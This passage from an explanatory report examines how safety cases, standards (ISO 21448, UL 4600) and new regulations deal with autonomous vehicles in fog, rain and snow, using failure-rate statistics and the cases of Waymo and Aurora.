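But the same patch of fog can make both checks fail, especially if they use the same cameras. If degradation detection fails in half of the cases in which perception misses someone, the fleet will hit a pedestrian about once every four years. A reviewer with little time should look at this multiplication first, because the result can be wrong by a factor of ten even if every number in it is correct.

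A developer can answer a defeater with more evidence or with a narrower claim. If nobody has tested the car in fog at night, the developer can honestly claim only that it is acceptably safe in fog by day.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

A car can miss a pedestrian in fog even when every part works as designed. An older standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers designs that work correctly but are not good enough. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), it concerns two kinds of functional insufficiency: incomplete requirements and technical limitations. A network that loses pedestrians in fog has a technical limitation, while the requirements are incomplete if the operational design domain (ODD) permits fog but gives no minimum visibility.

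An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a car whose radar has a narrow field of view. The car works as intended on a straight road, but on a bend, a slower vehicle in the same lane can be outside the radar's view, and the car may not brake for it. The bend and the slower vehicle together trigger the failure, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on the surrounding traffic.

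*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) applies this to objects that a car fails to detect. The triggering condition then includes the object and whatever helps to hide it, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance. A list of hazards therefore needs entries more specific than "fog", such as "a pedestrian in grey clothes, more than 40 metres away, in fog at dusk", which a team can test.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a process in which the team first defines the ODD, then identifies triggering conditions, builds scenarios around them and turns these into concrete tests. Slice discovery can reveal triggering conditions nobody had thought of.

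The standard divides scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian on a clear day, tested many times | Area 2: a pedestrian in fog whom the network is known to miss |
| Unknown | Area 4: untested weather that the car would handle | Area 3: untested weather in which the car would fail |

The aim is to make the hazardous areas small enough. As *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains, developers must explicitly evaluate the risk from known scenarios and show through statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is sufficiently low.

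Once a team has measured a weakness in fog, the scenario is in area 2 and the team must deal with it before launch. It can fix the weakness by retraining the network, adding radar or lowering the speed. If new recordings then show that the failure has gone or become rare enough, the scenario moves to area 1. Alternatively, the team can exclude fog from the ODD.

A car can still encounter fog after its ODD excludes it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that something must keep the car within its ODD, and that by default this is the autonomous system itself. A team that excludes fog no longer has to show that the car can drive in it, but has to show that the car will notice fog and leave in time. Waymo's flood restrictions failed in Atlanta because the weather alert came after the street had flooded.

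A team may also argue that a known failure is too rare to matter. ISO 21448 accepts a small remaining risk, but it warns against treating triggering conditions and traffic situations as independent. Suppose 0.1% of a fleet's miles are in fog and 1% contain a queue of stopped cars. If the two were independent, a car would meet a queue in fog in one mile out of 100,000. But fog causes crashes, which cause queues. If 5% of foggy miles contain a queue, the true figure is one in 20,000.

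### What failure-free miles can show

The simplest evidence for a safety case is a long record without failures. Let p be the probability of a failure in any one mile, and assume that the miles are independent of each other. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A team that has seen no failures can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest value it cannot reject is given by:

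(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n = 2.996 / n, or about 3/n

Ten million miles without a failure therefore show that the failure rate is at most 3 per 10 million miles. If 0.1% of those miles were in fog, the cars have driven only 10,000 miles in fog, and the bound for fog is 3 per 10,000 miles, which is a thousand times weaker. A car that fails once every 4,000 miles in fog would have an 8% chance of completing those 10,000 miles without a failure.

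Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, used the same calculation to work out how far autonomous cars would have to drive to prove they are as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

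If fog makes up 0.1% of all driving, the same hundred cars would need 12,500 years to collect 275 million miles in it. That estimate is somewhat too high, because people probably have more fatal crashes per mile in fog, and the cars would only have to match that higher rate. But few agencies publish how far people drive in fog, so the rate is hard to estimate.

Crashes are more frequent than deaths, so they are easier to count. Human drivers have 190 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, and a car could show that it does better by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash. If 0.1% of Waymo's nearly 200 million driverless miles were in fog and the cars had no crashes in those miles, the upper bound on the crash rate in fog would be 1,500 per 100 million miles, about eight times the overall human rate. If the share were 1%, which a company could aim for by sending cars out on foggy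 mornings, the bound would be 150.

One failure in n miles raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the team needs 58% more miles to support the same claim. Estimating a rate takes more data than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. For fog alone, it would take 8.8 trillion miles, as much as everyone in the United States drives in about three years.

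Miles in fog are also far from independent. The 10,000 miles may come from 20 mornings with similar fog. If failures depend mainly on the kind of fog, the team has only 20 trials, and the car could still fail on up to 14% of foggy mornings.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot demonstrate safety through test driving alone and need other methods as well. Splitting the claim, as in the fog example, is one such method. To show that perception misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 at 60 metres, a team needs about 3,000 varied track runs without a miss, which is expensive but feasible. But the team then has to defend the assumptions that connect track results to performance on the road.

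Another method is to count events that come before crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission presentation on such indicators, which used a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88%, and time to collision did so with 83%. These indicators could give an earlier signal in fog than crashes do, but a car calculates them from its own perception, so a pedestrian it never detected will not appear as a near miss.

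In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Any developer would take many precautions, which already give people some confidence in the car, so the useful question is how much the miles add to that confidence.

Suppose a car's failure rate in fog is either one per million miles or one per 5,000 miles. Its chance of driving 10,000 miles in fog without failing is 99% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one. If it does so, a reviewer who was 50% sure of the lower rate should become 88% sure, and one who was 90% sure should become 98.5% sure. The result still depends heavily on the reviewer's earlier confidence, which in a safety case has to come from the track tests and the hazard analysis.

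### UL 4600 and Waymo's readiness decisions

ISO 21448 describes how to find and reduce hazards. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, describes how to write the safety case for a vehicle without a human supervisor. It calls for a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence throughout the system's life but does not prescribe any technology, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, a page from its publisher, ULSE. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for higher levels of automation and recommends supplementing them with UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083.

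Much of UL 4600 consists of prompts, which are topics a safety case should address. ULSE gives two examples for self-driving lorries: what happens if mud covers a sensor, and whether the vehicle can identify hazardous weather and adjust its driving. The developer has to add prompts for its own ODD. According to the text of the 2023 edition, as ANSI reproduces it, the standard's requirements are necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

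UL 4600 leaves the decision to launch with the developer. UL states that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail criteria for safety. Two companies could both conform to it even if one stops its cars when visibility falls to 300 metres and the other at 80 metres. This flexibility is reasonable because a slow shuttle can safely drive in thicker fog than a lorry on a motorway. But a passenger cannot tell from a car's conformity to UL 4600 how well it copes with fog.

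In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo says it will deploy its cars under new operating conditions when it determines, using its safety methods, that they are ready. Reviewers base their approval on a set of metrics, and Waymo monitors the cars after launch to see whether they meet those metrics.

*Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises a later version of Waymo's approach as layered, credible and dynamic. Waymo sorts hazards into layers for the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and its operation in service, and sets acceptance criteria for each. The Case Credibility Assessment then checks whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy. The approach is dynamic because it treats safety before launch as a prediction, and the company gains confidence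 in that prediction as the cars drive.

A car would then be ready for fog only if the predicted risk met the criteria in every layer. Even a car that recognises pedestrians well would not be ready if there were too few support staff to handle the whole fleet stopping at once. Waymo does not appear to have published the values it requires for any kind of weather, so outsiders who understand the procedure still cannot check the decision.

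The cars that drove into floods in 2026 had presumably passed such a review, which shows that a careful prediction can still be wrong.

### What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, use credible test environments, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor the car after launch. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

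The forum adopted two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice of 30 July gave countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the countries object.

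Both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained at a UN session in March (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) notes that the draft also required cars to manage the boundaries of their ODD safely and to reach a minimal risk condition where necessary. A manufacturer would therefore choose its own fog limit, but would have to show that the car stays within it.

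Some details are still undecided. In September 2026, Britain sent the drafting group questions about what should happen after a car has left its ODD or stopped in a minimal risk condition, including whether the system should then switch itself off. A guidance document on the structure of safety cases followed in November.

The UN framework does not cover driver assistance, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so it would not apply to a system like Tesla's FSD (Supervised). A separate UN regulation for such systems, published in the EU's official journal, states that they may not recognise certain environmental conditions and that the driver is expected to be in control at all times. It therefore relies on driver control, a safeguard that fog and glare weaken.

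The European Commission set EU rules for fully automated vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which it has since amended. The original text's definition of operational safety covers hazards from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight, and its examples of critical scenarios include heavy rain and low sun that dazzles the cameras. A manufacturer has to describe the car's ODD and explain how the car stays safe when conditions exceed it, for example by lowering its top speed or manoeuvring to a safe stop. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, then assesses the system.

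The same regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations" within the ODD. This could refer to average risk across all driving or to risk in each situation. If 0.1% of a car's driving is in fog, and it has ten times the human risk there but half the human risk elsewhere, its total risk is about 51% of the human level. The definition would allow this car to drive in fog if risk is averaged, but not if each situation is judged separately. A safety case with a separate claim for fog avoids the ambiguity.

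Britain supported the UN rules and has its own law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act's safety principles must require self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the government planned to have the full regulatory system working in the second half of 2027. China went further in July 2026 with a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027.

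The United States has no comparable federal requirement. It has signed the 1998 agreement, but NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is expected to begin incorporating a global regulation into its own rules and can give notice that it will not. NHTSA has so far chosen voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation that runs for at least a year and may cover a chapter on safety cases, among other topics. States can set their own conditions. When California first allowed driverless cars in 2018, for example, it required manufacturers to list situations, such as snow and fog, in which their cars could not drive themselves reliably.

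### Developers who judge their own cases

The developer writes the safety case and chooses the evidence. In the United States, it also decides whether the case is good enough. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA in February 2026 that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". A team that has spent two years on a fog system and has a launch date in October will find it hard to be eager to look for defeaters, the reasons its argument might be wrong.

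UL 4600 requires an independent assessment in addition to the developer's own, but the assessor may be an employee of the company, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessment report covers only how far the developer has met the standard, not what the safety case contains. An employee from another department can find real mistakes, but the public has no way to tell whether that happened.

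A better reply is that only the developer knows the system well enough to write the case. An outside engineer would need months to learn why a network misses people in fog, and a fixed government test might reward developers for passing it rather than for making the car safe. This is a good argument for letting developers write the case, but not for letting them decide whether it is sound. Under the UN and EU approach, an authority reviews the case, and Consumer Reports notes that the UN draft also allowed for confirmatory tests. How well this works will depend on whether the authorities' staff can find errors like the flawed multiplication in the fog example.

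Monitoring after launch provides another check, because a false claim should eventually show up in the record, though this may take a long time in rare weather. Consumer Reports wants companies to report whether a car was outside its ODD at the time of a crash, whether it had started to move to a minimal risk condition, whether remote staff were involved, and how many miles the fleet had driven. For fog, the companies would also have to report the miles driven in each range of visibility.

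An authority could also repeat part of the developer's testing. In a Consumer Reports survey from December 2024, 59% of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" for autonomous vehicles and another 20% somewhat supported it. For the imaginary robotaxi, such a test would need a track, measured fog and a dummy 60 metres ahead. The authority could publish the distance at which the car recognised the dummy without revealing anything about the car's software. It would have to vary the dummy's clothes, the light and the fog's density between tests so that developers could not train their cars for a single known scene.

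## What caution costs, and how weather limits are lifted

People also crash in bad weather. If a company keeps its robotaxis parked in those conditions, some of its passengers will drive themselves, when they can see less and need more distance to brake than usual. If the robotaxis would have driven more safely, the restriction causes crashes. Waiting to launch until a car can handle all weather does more harm, because people also keep driving on clear days, when the car may already be safer than they are.

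The extra risk that bad weather poses to human drivers is hard to measure. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) collected about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements of human drivers in parts of California, Arizona and Texas, and 4.9% of them were on wet roads. To calculate the risk per mile, we would also need the share of miles driven on wet roads, which the mileage data don't include. If that share was 3%, people crashed about 1.7 times as often per mile on wet roads as on dry ones, but if it was 5%, the rates were practically the same.

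### Lives lost by waiting

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting comes from RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing autonomous cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran 500 scenarios that varied assumptions such as how quickly people buy the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* puts the benefit at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

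RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than people | Nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early launch saves 520,000 more lives, although its cars are much worse at first. Few people own one in the early years, and by 2035 the cars are about 90% safer than human drivers.

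This result depends on the assumption that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads in large numbers. If simulation and supervised test drives could make them nearly perfect sooner, a launch that waits for that point could happen earlier. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, but states that this did not influence the research.

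Kalra herself thought the right time to launch was probably between "better than average" and "nearly perfect", because a single crash could cause a public backlash that halts the industry. Teoh and colleagues name two crashes that were each enough to shut down an individual company's driverless programme. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

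RAND's argument is strong against postponing the whole launch, but much weaker against a weather limit. If the excluded weather accounts for 2% of road deaths, keeping the cars out of it for all 50 years would save about 22,000 fewer lives out of 1.1 million, while the 20-year delay would save 520,000 fewer. The loss from the weather limit would be that high only if the cars were as good in that weather as in any other.

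### What Waymo's crash record covers

Waymo's cars now provide actual results to compare with such projections. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had about 180 crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance. That is a reduction of 82% (0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77). Waymo's figures also show reductions of 95% for crashes with serious injuries and 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians.

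The human rate comes from police and mileage records for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a county. It also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

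Waymo does not adjust its comparison separately for weather. It argues that comparing drivers in the same places implicitly accounts for many driving conditions. This approach works for the local climate, but less well for individual storms. When Waymo suspends its service during a flood, the miles and crashes of people who keep driving still count toward the human crash rate, while the parked robotaxis add neither to Waymo's. Snow is missing from both records because Waymo's cities had no appreciable snowfall in the period. Almost 60% of Waymo's miles come from Phoenix and Los Angeles, which are both fairly dry.

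But avoiding storms cannot explain much of Waymo's 82% advantage. Suppose people do 2% of their driving in weather that Waymo avoids, and crash three times as often per mile as in other weather. This would raise their average crash rate by 4%. Excluding those miles and crashes would lower Waymo's advantage only to about 81%.

For the same reason, the overall figure is weak evidence about safety in fog. If 0.1% of Waymo's miles were in dense fog, its cars would have driven about 271,000 miles in it. Even if they had crashed there at ten times the average human rate, adding ten injury crashes to Waymo's total, the overall reduction would still be 81%.

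Teoh and colleagues provide an independent check, although they had to use Waymo's mileage figures. They read the descriptions of driverless-car crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. They caution that the result may not apply to places where Waymo launches later.

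Two of the 64 crashes (3%) were on wet roads, compared with 4.9% for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true share could be anywhere from 0.4% to 11%. Nobody can say whether Waymo's cars handle wet roads better or worse than people do without knowing how far the cars drove on them. Waymo could supply much of this missing information by publishing its mileage by weather, since its cars already estimate rain and fog as they drive.

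Some of the cars' advantage probably carries over to bad weather. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and a robotaxi is never drunk or distracted, even in fog. A company has to measure whether that makes up for the robotaxi's poorer perception.

### Launch, limit or wait

Suppose a company wants to launch robotaxis in a city where its future passengers now drive themselves 10 million miles a year, 1% of them in fog. Per mile, the robotaxi has a quarter as many injury crashes as human drivers in clear weather but three times as many in fog. The table shows the assumed rates per million miles. The numbers are invented, but the clear-weather rates are similar to those in Waymo's comparison.

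| | People | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 4 | 1 |
| Fog | 8 | 24 |

The company expects to take two years to fix the problem in fog. Until then, it can launch everywhere, launch but keep its cars parked in fog, or wait. The next table shows the injury crashes per year for each choice, assuming for now that passengers drive themselves whenever they can't get a robotaxi.

| Choice | Crashes in clear weather | Crashes in fog | Total |
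|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 39.6 | 0.8 | 40.4 |
| Launch everywhere | 9.9 | 2.4 | 12.3 |
| Launch with a fog limit | 9.9 | 0.8 | 10.7 |

Waiting is by far the worst choice. Launching without any limit prevents 28 crashes a year, even though the car performs poorly in fog. It would be worse than waiting only if fog made up more than about 16% of all driving. Adding the fog limit prevents another 1.6 crashes a year and keeps nearly all the benefit of launching now.

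The limit is more valuable if a crash in fog could lead the authorities to shut the service down. During a two-year shutdown, people would drive themselves again and have about 60 more injury crashes than with the limited service. Even a 5% chance of such a shutdown would add an expected three crashes, more than the 1.6 that the limit prevents directly.

The result depends on the limit working. If some cars are still on the road when fog forms, as happened with floods in Atlanta and San Francisco, some of the crashes in fog will still happen.

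### What stranded riders do instead

When riders can't get a robotaxi in fog, some will wait for the fog to lift or stay at home. Suppose half the riders drive, 30% wait and take a robotaxi in clear weather, and 20% cancel. The drivers would have 0.40 crashes a year and those who wait would have 0.03, for a total of 0.43, compared with 0.8 if everyone drove.

This changes how good the robotaxi has to be before the company should lift the limit. The 0.43 crashes per 100,000 miles of planned trips equal 4.3 per million miles. Lifting the limit would reduce crashes only if the robotaxi's rate in fog were below 4.3. A robotaxi that matched the human rate of 8 would increase the number of crashes, because it would carry people through the fog who would otherwise have waited or stayed at home.

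But a cancelled trip also harms passengers, who may miss a shift or hospital appointment, and a count of crashes leaves out this harm. A company that included it could reasonably accept a rate somewhat above 4.3.

The riders who drive may also be worse drivers than average. Late at night, some people take a robotaxi because they have been drinking. If the half who drive themselves had 60 crashes per million miles in fog instead of 8, they would cause three crashes a year, compared with 2.4 for the robotaxis, so the fog limit would cause more crashes than it prevented. A company could reduce this risk by arranging human-driven taxis for stranded riders.

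No one appears to have published what Waymo's riders did when the company paused its Bay Area service in November 2026. Waymo could find out by asking them in its app.

### When the crash rate in fog is uncertain

A company about to launch will not know its cars' exact crash rate in fog. Suppose it thinks the rate is equally likely to be 2 or 46 crashes per million miles. The average is 24, so the expected number of crashes is the same as if the rate were known to be 24. But the company could now make a better decision if it found out which rate is true.

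If half the stranded riders drive, as above, the trips planned for foggy periods lead to 0.43 crashes a year under the limit. Without the limit, they would lead to 0.20 crashes if the true rate is 2, and 4.6 if it is 46. Keeping the limit adds 0.23 crashes a year at the lower rate and prevents 4.17 at the higher one, so the company should be about 95% sure of the lower rate before it launches without a limit.

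The company could gain that confidence from test drives. Suppose 50 cars with safety drivers cover a total of 100,000 miles in fog. At 25 mph, this takes 80 hours per car, roughly the number of foggy hours the city has in a year. The chance of driving that far without an injury crash is 82% if the true rate is 2, but only 1% if it is 46. If the cars have no injury crashes, the company can be about 99% sure of the lower rate and lift the limit.

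This is harder in practice because safety drivers prevent crashes, so the company would have to work out which of their interventions had prevented one. The miles may also come from only a few similar mornings. Launching without a limit would provide similar evidence, but passengers and pedestrians would bear the risk.

### Aurora's trucks in dust, wind and rain

Aurora, which runs self-driving trucks on highways in the southern United States, has lifted its weather limits in stages. Its *Capability spotlight* (2023) describes how the company scheduled hauls for clear conditions two years before its first driverless runs. Aurora also trained its software to respond to sudden bad weather, since storms in Texas are often short and intense.

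Aurora began driverless runs in the spring of 2025. A few months earlier, it had announced in its *4Q24 Shareholder Letter* (2025) that it would add night driving and rain in the second half of the year. Night driving began in July. Aurora then had to prepare for dust storms before it could open a route from Fort Worth to El Paso. According to its *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025), the trucks' combination of sensors sees through dense dust twice as far as cameras can. Trucking Dive reports that the trucks still slow down in dust and, if necessary, pull over or leave the highway.

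Validating driverless operation in rain and heavy wind took Aurora a couple of weeks longer than planned. In its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), published in February, the company announced that its latest software had passed validation for rain, fog and heavy wind. It also reported that bad weather had constrained its driverless operations in Texas roughly 40% of the time in 2025.

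That is a large share for a state with so many dry days. Long routes may be one reason, because a truck needs acceptable weather the whole way. If a route has four sections and each is clear 88% of the time, independently of the others, the whole route is clear only 60% of the time. Neighbouring sections often have the same weather, so the real effect would be smaller. A robotaxi company can more easily close one district and keep driving in the others.

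A company that sells round-the-clock driving has a strong financial reason to lift weather limits, so outsiders need to know how it decided its trucks were ready. Aurora's February letter gives no rainfall rates, visibility distances or test results, but the company's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) gives some idea of the general procedure. On the route between Dallas and Laredo, Aurora ran supervised trucks first and validated driverless operation within six weeks. It was also testing its second generation of hardware on roads, on tracks and in the lab.

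In May, Aurora was still planning to validate its trucks for "more severe rain" in the next software release, so the permission for rain evidently had an upper limit. It was also adding better sensor cleaning and real-time rerouting, which could help trucks avoid storms. By July the second-generation trucks were on the road, according to Aurora (2026). As of December 2026, it is unclear whether they are allowed to drive without a human in severe rain.

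By April 2026, Aurora's trucks had driven more than 370,000 driverless miles without a collision that the company attributes to its system. The 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the rate of such collisions at about 8 per million miles. There is much less evidence for rain, because the trucks had driven only about 120,000 of those miles since January, when permission to drive in rain took effect. If a tenth of these were in rain, the upper bound for rain would be 250 per million miles. The case for letting the trucks drive in rain therefore rests mainly on tests whose results Aurora has not published in its letters.

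### Robotaxis in snow

Waymo has been preparing for snow for years, but in July 2025 its director of product management, David Margines, told officials in Boston that it had not yet validated its cars for driverless operation in snow or on snow-covered ground, according to the Denver Gazette (2025). Its fifth-generation system could handle cold weather and light snow, and the company was designing the sixth generation for severe winter conditions.

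One obstacle was the lack of data. *Is Waymo ready for winter?* reports that snow often makes up less than 5% of Waymo's driving data, and rarer conditions only a fraction of a percent. To collect more, the company tested in Upstate New York, Michigan and the Sierra Nevada, alongside track tests and simulations. Waymo was still validating its sixth-generation system in November 2025, when it began driving in Minneapolis (Waymo, 2025). The system includes equipment to keep the sensors clear of snow and ice.

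Westword reports that after Waymo arrived in Denver in September 2025, the city had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century, so the cars had few chances to practise in snow there. Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp replied that the whole fleet learns from what one car encounters, for example in a Minneapolis snowstorm. This is plausible for skills such as recognising snow or controlling a skid. But a company also needs to know which streets Denver ploughs and where a car can stop without blocking them, which it can't learn in Minneapolis.

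Waymo opened its driverless service in Denver to the public on 1 September 2026, as Blyn (2026) reports in *Driverless Waymo taxis now available for booking in Denver*. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that the city averages about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, compared with less than five inches in Nashville, previously the coldest city with the service. At the launch, Waymo did not say whether its cars would drive in snow, but it has said that they come to a safe stop when conditions deteriorate.

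The comparison works better for a shower than for a snowstorm. Snow can fall all day and stay on side streets long after it stops falling. Suppose Denver has 15 days of snowfall a year, and each leaves some streets covered for two more days. A ban on driving during snowfall would stop service for 15 days a year, while a ban on driving on snow-covered streets would stop it for up to 45 days on those streets. Waymo could shorten the longer suspension by keeping its cars on ploughed main roads, but passengers on side streets would have to walk through the snow to reach a car.

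Waymo launched in Denver in September, which gave it some time to operate there before winter. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced whether its driverless cars there may carry passengers during snowfall, or how much snow on the road would make them stop.
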